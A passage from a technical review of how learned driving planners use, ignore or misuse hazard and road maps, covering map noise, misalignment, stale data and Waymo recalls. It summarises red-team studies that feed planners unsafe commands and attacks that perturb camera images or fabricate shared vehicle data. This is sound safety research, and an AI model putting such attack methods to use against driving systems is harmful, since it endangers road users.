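*Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives another reason why a planner may ignore an input. Planners ignored over 30% of alternative commands at intersections, partly because each scene in the training data came with only one command. If the scene alone predicts what the driver did, the network can fit the data without using the command. The same could happen with a hazard map if the training data never show the same road with different hazards. Adding the other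 feasible commands to 14,918 intersection scenes improved compliance across several types of planner.

In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave planners commands that would cause a collision or take the car off the road if obeyed. Across 300 NAVSIM scenes, these commands reduced the AutoVLA planner's score from 88.2 to 70.7. CuriousVLA, the most resistant planner tested, lost 6.2 points. Random commands may have had little effect on Transfuser partly because few were dangerous in the scenes where they occurred.

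A planner that ignores all instructions would pass a test that uses only unsafe ones, so Xie and colleagues also measured whether planners follow safe instructions. On 150 closed-loop CARLA routes with unsafe instructions, the planner SimLingo had 66 collisions, and 166 when they prompted it to prioritize instructions. But on empty roads with safe instructions, it completed none of the requested lane changes, so it may have resisted unsafe instructions partly because it could not follow them.

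Training on five times as much data made Xie and colleagues' own baseline planner safer under unsafe instructions, but reduced its compliance with safe ones from 65.3% to 55.1%. They then labelled each training moment by whether the expert had followed the instruction at once, followed it cautiously or overridden it, and gave the planner a prediction of what would happen if it obeyed. Compliance with safe instructions rose to 83.0%, and the driving score under unsafe ones rose from 79.2 to 85.9. Better training can therefore improve both safety and compliance. Similar labels for a hazard map would require training scenes in which the expert had good reason to override the map.

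### What a small change in score can mean

If removing the map barely changes a planner's score, the planner may be robust, meaning that it uses a good map but can drive well without one. It may also never have used the map, or the benchmark may not require one. These explanations can overlap.

If a planner's trajectory never changes when an experimenter changes only the map, the planner is not using the map. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) applies this kind of test to commands. It freezes the camera images and the car's recent motion at 15, 5 and 0 metres from a junction's stop line, then requests each legal manoeuvre in turn and also tries giving no instruction. *ICR-Drive* (2026) makes a similar comparison in closed loop, changing the instruction while keeping the route and the simulator's random seed fixed. With a hazard map, the experimenter could add, move or remove a mark, or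 supply the map of another scene.

To judge whether a change in trajectory was correct, the experimenter needs some scenes where only the map shows a real hazard, and others where the sensors clearly show that a marked hazard is not there. The experimenter also needs to check the benchmark by running a planner that lacks the relevant information, as Löwens and colleagues did in their tests without cameras.

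| Explanation | Remove a real hazard that only the map shows | Add a phantom hazard on clearly visible road | Score of a planner without the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust use | trajectory changes | trajectory stays the same | clearly lower |
| Disuse | trajectory stays the same | trajectory stays the same | clearly lower |
| Over-reliance | trajectory changes | trajectory changes | clearly lower |
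| Undemanding benchmark | either | either | about the same |

The effect of removing the map may also depend on whether the experimenter removes it before or after training. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained new planners without the road image, so these planners could learn to rely on the object list and the route instead. Their result suggests that a planner can do well on Bench2Drive without the image, but the planner trained with the image might still drive badly if the image were missing or wrong.

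## Noisy, misplaced and falsified maps

Random errors in single map cells partly cancel when a planner adds up the costs along a trajectory. A map rotated by a few degrees is wrong in the same direction everywhere, so adding up more cells does not help. Someone who falsifies a map can choose errors that do not cancel at all. Most measurements of these errors come from related tasks, such as map building, or from hand-written planners, so they are only indirect evidence about learned planners that use hazard maps.

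### Noise in single cells

If the cells under a trajectory's T points have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of σ√T, or about 6σ for 40 points. The cost of a hazard, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of points on it. In the earlier example, the pothole mark covers three points. At the same speed, a lane closure 20 metres long covers 18. If each point on a hazard adds 1 to the sum, the closure's signal-to-noise ratio is six times the pothole's.

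More errors cancel when the planner reads more cells. On a grid with 25 cm cells, a planner that reads points 1.1 metres apart skips at least three cells between readings. Spacing the points less than one cell apart cancels no further error, because two points in the same cell share its error.

Even a slight correlation between errors weakens the cancellation. If every pair of errors along the trajectory has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the sum is

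σ√(T[1 + (T − 1)ρ])

With 40 points and σ = 0.05, this is 0.32 for independent errors and 0.70 for a correlation of only 0.1.

Errors on real maps are often correlated. Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, point out that when a calibration fault shifts one point of a lane line, it probably shifts the neighbouring points too. They tested a program that forecasts other vehicles' movements, giving it a map and an estimate of the map's errors. When the estimate treated each point's error as independent, 8.0% of forecasts ended more than two metres from the truth. When it allowed the points on a line to shift together, the figure fell to 6.5%. The test measured forecasting rather than planning, but it suggests that independent noise is a poor model of real map errors.

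In closed-loop driving, two imitation-trained planners in *Shift & Drift* (2026) lost about ten points more when errors in the car's motion drifted slowly than when the errors jittered independently. In one run, the car drifted from the middle of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. These errors were in the car's motion rather than in a map, but a persistent map error could have a similar effect.

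### Flickering lines

Many cars build a map of lane lines and road edges from their own sensors and rebuild it several times a second. A line can appear in one map, vanish from the next and then return. Researchers usually judge map builders by average precision, a score out of 100. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the real line is below a threshold, usually 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres, and the score averages the results for all three. The score treats each map separately, so it does not measure this flicker between maps.

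In *Stability Under Scrutiny*, Shan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the maps that 42 map builders and variants produced at different moments of the same drive. They measured whether each line was present at both moments, how far it moved and how much its shape changed. Accuracy and stability were largely independent. The map builder HRMapNet scored 67.2 for accuracy and 75.9 for stability, while StreamMapNet scored 63.3 and 91.9. Training a third builder, MapTR, for longer raised its accuracy from 44.1 to 50.5 but lowered its stability from 71.6 to 68.2.

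The stability scores understate how often lines flicker. A line that is present at one moment and absent at the other still gets half credit for presence, so MapTR's presence score of 91.2 means that lines appeared or vanished in about 18% of comparisons. A line missing at both moments gets full credit, so a map can score as stable even if it consistently leaves out a real line.

Shan and colleagues illustrate two possible consequences, though neither is a result from a planner. In one, a lane line vanishes while the car is overtaking, and the car steers towards the kerb. In the other, flickering lines make another vehicle's lane change look like a collision course.

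Flicker in a hazard map would matter most near the point where the planner changes its choice. In the pothole scene with λ = 1, the car swerves if the map gives the pothole a cost above 2. If a mark with a cost of 3 keeps disappearing and reappearing, the plan alternates between swerving and staying in the lane, and the car may end up somewhere in between. Averaging recent maps would steady the plan, but the average cost exceeds 2 only if the mark appears in more than two thirds of them. A real pothole that appears in 60% of the maps has an average cost of 1.8, so the car drives into it.

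Averaging also delays the response to new hazards. If the planner averages over one second, a newly detected pothole takes two thirds of a second to reach a cost of 2, and the car travels 7.4 metres in that time.

### Misplaced maps

When the car's estimate of its heading is wrong by an angle δ, the mark for a hazard at distance d straight ahead shifts sideways by d sin δ. With an error of 2.5°, the mark for a hazard 50 metres ahead shifts by 2.2 metres, more than half the width of a 3.5-metre lane, so a hazard in the middle of the car's lane appears in the next lane.

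| Distance ahead | 1° error | 2.5° error | 5° error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.17 m | 0.44 m | 0.87 m |
| 30 m | 0.52 m | 1.31 m | 2.61 m |
| 50 m | 0.87 m | 2.18 m | 4.36 m |

The displacement shrinks as the car approaches the hazard, but perhaps too late. At 40 km/h, the car is 4.5 seconds from a hazard 50 metres ahead. With a constant heading error of 2.5°, the displacement falls to half a metre only when the hazard is 11.5 metres away, about one second before the car reaches it. Averaging successive maps does not help, because they all displace the hazard to the same side. By contrast, a half-metre error in the car's position displaces every mark by half a metre at any distance.

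Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, found that heading errors can do much more harm than position errors. They trained a map-building network on misaligned maps and tested it against correct ones. Random position errors with a standard deviation of half a metre lowered its accuracy from 45.8 to 42.1. Adding heading errors of up to 3° lowered it to 34.0. These results do not cover how a trained network responds to a misaligned map on the road.

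*D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) tested the second case, again in map building rather than planning. Its system takes camera images and a stored map of drivelines, which are curves showing the path through each lane. From these it predicts visible features: lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings. The researchers shifted and rotated the stored map at random, and compared systems trained with and without such errors. The error sizes in the table are standard deviations, so about a third of the rotations in the 2.5° test were larger than 2.5°.

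| Error in the stored map's position | Accuracy, trained with errors | Accuracy, trained without errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Turned, 2.5° | 37.3 | 35.9 |
| Turned, 5° | 34.7 | 31.2 |
| Shifted, 0.5 m | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Shifted, 1 m | 36.0 | 32.2 |
| Shifted, 2 m | 31.8 | 26.0 |
| Shifted 2 m and turned 5° | 32.3 | 25.4 |

Training with errors recovered only about a sixth of the loss at a rotation of 2.5° and a quarter at 5°. The system covered only 30 metres ahead of the car, and at that distance a 2.5° rotation moves a line by 1.3 metres. On a map reaching 50 metres, the most distant lines would move further.

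When Shon and colleagues removed the driveline map during testing, the system scored 37.8. This score gives a rough break-even point, the map error at which using the map is no better than ignoring it. For these systems, it is a little below 2.5° for rotations and between 0.5 and 1 metre for shifts. With a shift of 2 metres, even the system trained with errors scored six points less than it would have without the map, so it had not learned to disregard a badly misplaced one. Part of this loss may have come from the system's memory of its own earlier predictions, which the same position errors also misplaced.

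A wrong map can do more harm if it looks plausible. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a map builder that uses an ordinary navigation map and scores 26.6 when that map is correct. The score fell to 20.1 with navigation maps from random locations, some of them nowhere near a road, and to 17.8 with maps from other real driving scenes. A comparable system with no navigation map scored 22.4. A map with no road near the car is easier to recognise as wrong than a map of a different junction. Using wrong maps from other scenes in 10% of training raised the score with such maps from 17.8 to 24.0, but lowered the score with correct maps from 26.6 to 24.7.

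Training with misplaced maps also helped a model that generates driving video. *GeoSCope* (Kästingschäfer, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) guides the model with a three-dimensional map of a route. After training with the map up to 3 metres out of place, the model tolerated errors of that size and still did better than a model without the map. The model makes video for testing planners and does not choose trajectories.

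A small alignment error can also create phantom hazards. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016), in *Watch This*, drove a modified golf cart with two lidars around pedestrian areas of Milton Keynes. Their hand-made cost map treated a cell as an obstacle if the heights measured within it varied widely. When they tilted one lidar's calibration by 1°, the two lidars gave different heights for the same flat ground. At 10 metres, this tilt shifts the measured height by about 17 cm, the height of a high kerb.

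When the researchers deliberately made the calibration wrong, the hand-made cost map rejected 97.1% of the paths that people had driven, compared with 44.1% under the correct calibration. A cost map learned from human driving rejected 52.5%, up from 20.6%. Its training data apparently included the same fault, so it could learn that people drive over ground that looks the way the fault makes it look. The researchers only checked which paths the damaged maps would allow and did not use them to steer the cart.

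### Small losses of accuracy and large planning errors

In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) deliberately disturbed the camera images that a car uses to build its map. They used 100 nuScenes scenes in which one side of the road diverges from the other, as at forks and merges. Map-construction models tend to predict matching sides in such places. The main tests used Hybrid A*, a hand-written planner that searches for a drivable path. It used the map directly and had no imitation prior that would disfavor unusual paths.

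One group of tests used interference designed to make the map show the edge of a turn in the wrong place. The map's overall accuracy fell only from 47.1 to 44.4 with one kind of interference and to 44.5 with another. But the share of scenes in which a planned path crossed the real road edge rose from 10% to 27% and 21%, respectively. The table also includes four less carefully aimed versions of the interference.

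| Loss of accuracy for road edges, in points | Scenes with an unsafe path |
|---|---|
| 0 (no interference) | 10% |
| 1.6 | 22% |
| 2.1 | 14% |
| 2.3 | 11% |
| 2.7 | 27% |
| 3.0 | 21% |
| 4.7 | 21% |

With only 100 scenes, differences of a few percentage points could be chance. But a 1.6-point drop in accuracy produced twice as many unsafe scenes as a 2.3-point drop, and the largest drop did not produce the most unsafe scenes. With a different map builder, VectorMapNet, the same interference lowered edge accuracy by up to 2.5 points, and the share of unsafe scenes stayed at about 25%.

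In another group of tests, the interference hid turns altogether. The map's overall accuracy fell further than in the tests with misplaced edges, to between 40 and 42, and the planner failed to reach at least one destination in 44% of scenes, up from 27%. However, failing to find a path is usually less dangerous than driving over a kerb.

Average accuracy predicts planning harm poorly, partly because it weights lines all around the car equally. The earlier bound on the margin implies that a planner's choice depends on errors along its best few trajectories. If one of a map's 20 lines is wrong, the average changes by about the same amount whether that line is the kerb the car is turning along or one it has already passed. *AMap* (2025) reports that accuracy ahead of the car and accuracy behind it affect later driving tasks differently, and proposes scoring the two areas separately.

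The score also doesn't depend on the direction of an error. If the map shows a kerb half a metre too far out, the planner may put a wheel over the real one, whereas if it shows the kerb half a metre too far in, the car only loses some space. The score reflects the size of an error only coarsely. A kerb 45 cm out of place counts as correct at all three thresholds, and one 1.6 metres out of place counts the same as one 10 metres out of place.

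Lou and colleagues also tested VAD, a learned planner that builds its own map. In an open-loop test with disturbed images, the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's rose from 0.77 to about 3.7 metres. This is large for a three-second plan, but the map may not be the cause, because VAD also uses the disturbed images for everything else. The distance was almost the same in all four versions of the test, although the map's accuracy varied from 19.4 to 25.3.

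Retraining MapTR on more scenes with uneven roads reduced the share of unsafe scenes from 26% to 21% under one kind of interference, but the share rose from 17% to 18% under the other. The researchers also reproduced the map errors with a test vehicle on closed roads, but did not use the false maps to control it.

### False reports from vehicles and users

A hazard map that combines reports from many people can be wrong because some of them lie. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) describes experiments with Waze in which software posing as phones could report accidents and traffic jams that did not exist. In large numbers, these fake users could outweigh real ones. Waze may have improved its checks since then, but the weakness applies to any map that relies on votes, because averaging over many reports works only if they come from different people.

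Vehicles can also send each other false information directly. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that it is true. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of false messages in a closed-loop traffic simulation with 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 sent false messages and another 150 adjusted their speed according to the messages they received.

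The simulation produced 66 collisions when no messages were false and 105 when vehicles reported false speeds. In one case, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind accelerated from almost zero and hit it two seconds later. A false report like this affects a planner in the same way as an omitted hazard, because it makes a stationary obstacle appear to be moving out of the way.

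The number of false messages did not predict the harm. There were 65 collisions when vehicles flooded the network with roughly twice as many messages, and 60 in the tests that included invented emergency-braking reports. But the responding vehicles acted on false braking reports only five times, so the lower total is not evidence that phantom hazards are harmless. Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds and vehicles that followed simple rules instead of a learned planner. They also turned off the simulator's safe-following check while a vehicle was acting on messages, which probably made collisions more likely.

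Vehicles that send accurate reports can still spread the effects of a false one. In one sequence, a false message made a waiting car move off. That car then accurately reported its own movement, and another car responded by moving off too. Checking the second message would not have found an error.

Small falsifications can be harder to detect than large ones. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, slightly altered the positions of real objects in data shared between vehicles. As with the disturbed road maps, small, well-placed errors caused unsafe behaviour, such as needless hard braking, in up to 50% of scenarios. The changes largely escaped existing defences.

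### Hidden and phantom hazards

If a false map hides a real hazard, the car does what it would have done without the map. Any harm comes from the hazard itself, which the car's own sensors may still detect in time. At 40 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres, so a closed lane may not be a problem on a straight road but could be one just beyond a bend, where the sensors would detect it later.

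If a phantom hazard covers part of the lane, the car may move into another one, as it did to avoid the map-only potholes in CARLA. If the hazard covers the whole road, the car may stop. A car following one second behind would then hit it if both cars braked equally hard from the same speed and the second driver took 1.5 seconds to react.

The two errors also require opposite ways of combining the map with the car's sensors. A planner that takes the higher of the map and sensor costs in each cell keeps hazards that the cameras detect but the map lacks, but it also keeps every phantom. A planner that takes the lower cost removes phantoms where the cameras show clear road, but it also removes real hazards that appear only on the map.

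Other vehicles with a view of the area can help detect both phantom and missing objects. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) describes a defence in which vehicles compare which areas each sees as occupied. In one scenario, the false data placed a phantom object in a car's blind spot, and another vehicle with a clear view exposed it when the object was 15 metres from the car. In another, the false data removed a real object during a lane merge. The car's own lidar points contradicted this, giving a warning 2.1 seconds before a possible collision.

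Across the scenarios, the warning came at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. A car at 40 km/h travels 17 metres in that time, which is enough distance to stop. At 100 km/h it travels 42 metres but needs about 55 to stop, even with no delay before braking.

Repeated phantoms can eventually have the same effect as hidden hazards. *C-V2X Security Requirements and Procedures* (2018), a survey of vehicle communication security, argues that false accident warnings reduce trust until vehicles or drivers ignore real ones. In the pothole scene, hitting a real pothole adds 3 to the total and swerving adds 2, so swerving at a mark is better only if more than two thirds of such marks are real. If a map has 100 real potholes, adding just over 50 phantoms that look the same makes it better to ignore every mark.

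## Stale and missing maps

A map can be out of date by the time a car uses it. After half a second the car has driven on, and after half a year a road crew may have moved the lanes. A program can correct for the car's own movement because the car measures it, but the car has no record of what road crews have changed. Maps also have gaps, and the planner's response to a gap depends on the number the program fills in.

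### Maps that arrive late

A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 7.5 metres in half a second, so on a car-centred map that is half a second old, a pothole 22.5 metres ahead appears 30 metres ahead. The program can fix this by shifting the map back by the distance driven since its timestamp. A 1% error in the measured speed then misplaces the pothole by only 7.5 cm, but an error of a tenth of a second in the timestamp misplaces it by 1.5 metres. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the car also turns 4.3 degrees in half a second. This shifts a pothole mapped 30 metres ahead more than 2 metres sideways, so the program has to rotate the map as well.

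This correction puts every mark where the hazard was on the ground half a second ago, but a moving hazard is no longer there. For a vehicle driving ahead at the same speed as the planner's own vehicle, the correction creates an error, because the distance between them has not changed.

| Hazard, with the car at 15 m/s | Error on an uncorrected map | Error after correcting for the car's motion |
|---|---|---|
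| Pothole | 7.5 m too far ahead | none |
| Vehicle ahead at the same speed | none | 7.5 m too near |
| Oncoming vehicle at 15 m/s | 15 m too far ahead | 7.5 m too far ahead |
| Cyclist crossing at 5 m/s | 7.5 m too far ahead, 2.5 m to the side | 2.5 m to the side |

With the corrected map, the planner might brake for a vehicle that is keeping its distance. It would also expect the oncoming vehicle a quarter of a second later than it arrives, which matters if the car is about to swerve round a pothole.

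A planner can partly correct for a late map if the map has layers for future moments. The grids of Zeng and colleagues are half a second apart, so if such a map arrived half a second late, the program could treat the second layer as the present one and shift the later layers to match. The planner would then have no layer for the last time step, and it would rely on forecast positions instead of old ones. That works well for a lorry at constant speed but badly for a cyclist who has just braked.

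Delay also uses up braking distance. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 37.5 metres to stop at a comfortable 3 m/s². If the program does not correct a map that is half a second old, and the car starts braking when the map shows a lane closure 37.5 metres ahead, the closure is really 30 metres ahead and the car has to brake at 3.75 m/s². The error is the distance covered in the last half second, so it shrinks as the car slows, and a planner that keeps replanning should brake harder in time. All these figures come from calculations, not driving tests with a delayed map.

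The closest measurement comes from map building. *NavMapFusion* reports that randomly displacing the system's navigation map noticeably reduced accuracy once the standard deviation of the displacement passed one metre. Training with one-metre errors kept accuracy close to its best for displacements of up to three metres. But a navigation map shows only roughly where the roads run, so a three-metre error matters much less there than in the position of a marked pothole.

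### Maps that are months old

A stored road map stays accurate until someone changes the road, and then it is wrong only where the road changed. The map's age therefore indicates only how likely a particular mark is to be out of date, not how large the error is.

If cities repair potholes at a steady rate, so that half are gone after 30 days, the probability that a marked pothole still exists after t days is 2^(−t/30). In the pothole scene, swerving is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of the marks are real, so it stops being worthwhile after about 17.5 days. If hitting the hazard added 20 to the total instead of 3, swerving would be worthwhile until only one mark in ten was real, which takes about 100 days. The numbers are invented, but they show that the date for removing a mark should depend on how much harm the hazard can do as well as how quickly crews repair it.

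A new road layout is harder to handle than a filled pothole because the old map can both show features that are gone and omit features that are new. If a crew moves a lane three metres to the left, the old map shows a lane where there is now a barrier and a verge where there is now a lane. Letting the old marks expire removes the false lane but does not add the new one.

### Empty cells

If the program stores a zero in cells that no sensor has covered, unmapped ground can look better than any mapped road. Suppose the road has no pothole and the map gives ordinary worn asphalt a cost of 0.1 per trajectory point. The lane-keeping and swerving trajectories differ at 25 of their 40 points, and at all 25 the swerve crosses unmapped cells. The map cost of staying in the lane is then 2.5 higher. At λ = 1, this outweighs the advantage of 2 that the imitation prior gives lane-keeping, so the car swerves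 onto unmapped ground.

A zero can also mean different things on different maps. The learned grid of Zeng and colleagues includes negative costs, so zero is in the middle of the range, and the planner prefers a zero cell only to cells with positive costs. The obstacle layers of Qiu and colleagues hold logits, so a zero means a 50% chance that the cell is occupied.

The opposite rule forbids the planner from crossing unknown cells. A four-second trajectory at 15 m/s covers 60 metres. If a bend hides everything beyond 40 metres, the rule allows only trajectories that average 10 m/s or less. Slowing down is sensible before a blind bend, but a strip of missing data across a straight, visible road would have the same effect, and the car might stop in front of it with traffic behind.

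Nav2, the robot navigation system, marks lethal obstacles with 254 and unknown space with 255 (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026, *Natural-Language to Nav2*). The separate code for unknown space helps only if every program that reads the grid handles it correctly. A planner that adds up the numbers would treat unseen ground as slightly worse than a wall. A program that reads the same byte as a signed number would get −1, which is slightly better than clean road.

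Combining map layers can again erase the distinction between known and unknown cells. In Chae and colleagues' system, a known cell takes the highest cost from any layer, so a low cost in one layer cannot clear an obstacle in another. But a known value can replace an unknown one. If an operator gives a whole zone a mild cost of 20 to discourage traffic, any unseen cells in that zone would presumably become known cells with that cost.

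In *ERA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an indoor robot stores a number for each map cell that rises when it sees an obstacle there and falls when it sees free space. It separately stores a flag for whether it has observed the cell at all. The flag distinguishes a cell with one sighting of each kind from a cell with none, since both can have a value of zero. The robot plans paths only through cells it has observed to be free, but it treats unseen space as a reason to explore.

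A hazard feed that arrives as a list also needs to include the streets it covers and the time of the last check. Otherwise, a street with no entries may be either safe or unchecked, and a lost connection looks the same as a road with no hazards. If the connection were lost, a planner that subtracts map costs from its own scores would fall back on the imitation prior without any warning that the map was missing.

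### Road lines missing from a navigation map

NavMapFusion's tests show what can happen when a network treats anything missing from its map as nonexistent. The system predicts lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings from camera images and from the road lines of OpenStreetMap, a public navigation map. The researchers removed random road lines during testing. Once more than 70% were gone, the system did worse than with no navigation map at all.

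The remaining lines were still correct, so the harm probably came from the missing ones. The system had trained on complete maps, where a place without a line usually had no road. When the researchers also removed lines during training, accuracy fell more gradually. Removing 10% worked best across the whole range of tests. Removing 20% gave better results than removing 30% when the map was complete, but worse results when many lines were missing.

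The tests with removed lines are better evidence of over-reliance on the map than the night scene that *NavMapFusion* also uses to illustrate it. In that scene, the system left out a side road that was missing from the navigation map, but the road was barely visible to the cameras, and a version without any navigation map missed it too.

The navigation map helped most far from the car, where the camera images were least useful for checking it. In an area 60 metres long around the car, accuracy was 35.6 with or without the map. The map raised accuracy from 22.4 to 26.6 in an area 100 metres long, and from 6.1 to 9.6 in one 150 metres long. An outdated line far from the car would probably have more influence than one nearby, and it would take longer to detect from the camera images.

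Removing lines from the map simulates roads built after the map was made, but not closed roads that the map still shows. The tests described earlier, which used maps of the wrong place, contain both kinds of error. Using maps of other real scenes, which did more harm than using maps of random spots, simulates a car that keeps using the map of a place it has left.

Training against plausible wrong maps also lowered the score with correct maps more. Putting maps of real scenes into 10% of the training lowered that score by 1.9 points, compared with 0.7 for maps of random spots. In both cases, the system then scored about 24 with the kind of wrong map it had trained on.

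### Meeting a hazard that the map lacks

*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) reports a field trial in which a four-wheeled robot was sent across a university test site. A long-range planner chose the route using a cost map made from satellite images, aerial lidar and OpenStreetMap. A short-range planner then followed it, using the robot's own sensors to avoid obstacles.

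On one route of about 1.7 km, the robot met a heap of sand that was not on the map. The short-range planner detected it and stopped the robot. The program then added a high-cost area to the map at the heap's estimated position, and the long-range planner found another way to the goal.

This omission was real rather than created by an experimenter on a grid, but it happened only once, and the robot never exceeded 2 m/s. At the same braking strength, a car at 15 m/s needs 56 times the stopping distance. The planners also searched for paths without an imitation prior, so the trial does not show how a learned driving planner would respond to the added mark. Viswanath and colleagues note that a fixed cost map cannot account for passing obstacles or seasonal changes in the ground.

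Even so, the robot did much better with the map than without it. On the four routes where the researchers tested both planners, operators intervened twice with the long-range planner and 14 times with the short-range planner alone. On one of these routes, the robot without the map climbed an embankment and came dangerously close to a lake. A map that omits some hazards can still be well worth using, provided that the robot can stop for them.

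Viswanath and colleagues trained the map on 1,130 km of recorded drives. A recorded drive shows that the ground is passable, but nobody may have tried the remaining ground, so they labelled it as unknown instead of impassable. With the drives alone, the map hardly separated popular routes from rarely used ones, with average scores only 0.019 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding mapped roads and the slope, height and surface data from aerial lidar widened the difference to 0.200. The map still underestimated how passable the ground was at the edges of vegetation, where passable ground looks unusual.

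Chae and colleagues measured the delay caused by a missing mark more directly. In a simulated warehouse, they blocked a corridor and compared a robot whose map marked the closure with one that had to discover it. The uninformed robot drove up to the blockage before taking another route. Over ten runs each, it averaged 114 seconds and the informed robot 86. In a physical maze with a small robot, the averages were 62 and 40 seconds, also over ten runs each. The robots lost nothing but time, because they could see the blockage and had room to turn back. A car on a motorway slip road does not have that room.

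### Marks that outlast the hazard

After its detour, the off-road robot had a new mark on its map showing the sand as a hazard. If someone removes the sand, the map will still show a hazard there unless the program can delete the mark.

Huang and colleagues compared several rules for removing marks from the map. Their robots search simulated homes for an object and estimate distances from ordinary camera images, with an average error of about 10%, which makes walls and furniture thicker on the map. The researchers replayed the same 120 journeys under each rule and counted the wrong and real obstacle cells left at the end. The last column covers the moments when an accurate map would still show the robot a reachable edge of unexplored space, and gives how often the damaged map showed none.

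| Rule for obstacle cells | Wrong cells left | Real cells left | Moments with nowhere new to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every obstacle (VLFM) | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Trust obstacle sightings far more than free ones (ApexNav) | 87% | 100% | 83% |
| Clear cells that the current view shows to be free (L3MVN) | 56% | 97% | 59% |
| Rebuild the map from the last 30 views | 24% | 45% | 53% |
| Let later views cancel earlier ones (ERA) | 24% | 89% | 45% |

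Rebuilding the map removes as many wrong cells as ERA's rule, but it also loses more than half of the real obstacles. ERA removes an obstacle from the map only when the robot looks again and sees free space. One such view cancels a single sighting, and two cancel any number of sightings, because the stored value has an upper limit. A cell that the robot does not see again keeps its old value.

Removing obstacles quickly was not enough on its own. When Huang and colleagues changed ApexNav's settings so that two free views would also clear an obstacle, 46% of the wrong cells remained and the share of real ones fell to 85%. ERA also traces which cells each line of sight has passed through and clears the ground the robot has driven over. The errors in this study came from misjudged distances rather than changes to the building, but the same rule would clear the old position of an object that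 someone had moved.

Wrong cells can also keep the robot from correcting them. They closed off doorways on the map, so the robot found nowhere left to explore and gave up before reaching viewpoints that would have shown the doorways were open. VLFM found its target in 68.2% of runs with a distance sensor but only 10.8% with estimated distances. ERA's removal rule raised the success rate with estimated distances to 50.7%. Sending the robot to look again from places it could still reach, even when no unexplored edge was available, raised it to 61.7%.

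A fleet of cars could have the same problem with a shared hazard map. If a false closure sends every car down another street, no car passes the spot to report that it is open. The planner would behave correctly according to its map, and the closure would stay on the map indefinitely. Someone would have to send a car to check, or the closure would need an expiry date.

In Chae and colleagues' warehouse system, an operator can close a zone for a set period of up to 24 hours, or between two stated times. The program fills the zone with lethal-obstacle costs and removes them when the closure ends. In one simulated run, the robot detoured round a closed zone, then replanned through it on the way to the same goal once the timer ran out. This run shows that the mechanism works, but one run isn't enough to judge how reliable it is.

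When a closed zone reopens, the program also has to remove the raised costs around it, or a ring of outdated costs would remain. Chae and colleagues tested this separately by closing and reopening a zone. Reopening it restored the earlier costs in the zone and in the 1.3 metres around it.

An end date can be wrong too. If roadworks overrun by two hours, the closure disappears from the map while the workers are still there. In Chae and colleagues' system, expiry removes only the operator's restriction and leaves any obstacles the sensors have detected, so the robot would still avoid a barrier in its path. But it could enter a zone where nothing yet blocks the way. The program also needs an accurate clock, and the operator's instruction has to be converted correctly into a restriction on the map. When four language models turned 150 written commands into restrictions, the system accepted 40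 incorrect results in total, six of which left out a closed zone or a rule to avoid people.

### Waymo's recalls

In 2024 Waymo recalled both its driving software and its map. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and follows a collision on 21 May 2024, when an empty car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. The filing lists four conditions that all had to be present. The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score. The pole was in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

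Waymo changed the software's response to poles and added the missing road edges to the map. All the affected cars had the new map by 6 June, 16 days after the collision. Because a utility pole is permanent, the earlier map described in the filing was more likely incomplete than outdated. The map was only part of the cause, since the collision also required the low damage score.

In the flood recall described earlier, the car drove on after detecting the water, so adding the flood to a map might not have helped. According to NHTSA, the interim remedy used both weather-related controls and map changes. Nobody knows in advance when a flood will drain, so tying a restriction to the weather has an advantage over setting a fixed end date, although water can remain after the rain stops.

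The closed-lane recall of June 2026 involved both planned roadworks and cones on the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

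The Phoenix closures were known in advance, so a current roadworks map could in principle have marked them. The filing does not establish whether the cars had such a map or describe how the planner weighs one hazard against another. As a remedy, Waymo introduced software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Operational changes also improved the identification of planned zones and gave remote staff more scope to help. Waymo submitted the first version of the report to NHTSA on 17 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

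The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo restricted its freeway driving elsewhere while it reviewed its performance. The November recall mentioned earlier followed the ban, according to Chen (2026) in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced that recall, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

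## Ways to make a planner tolerate a bad map

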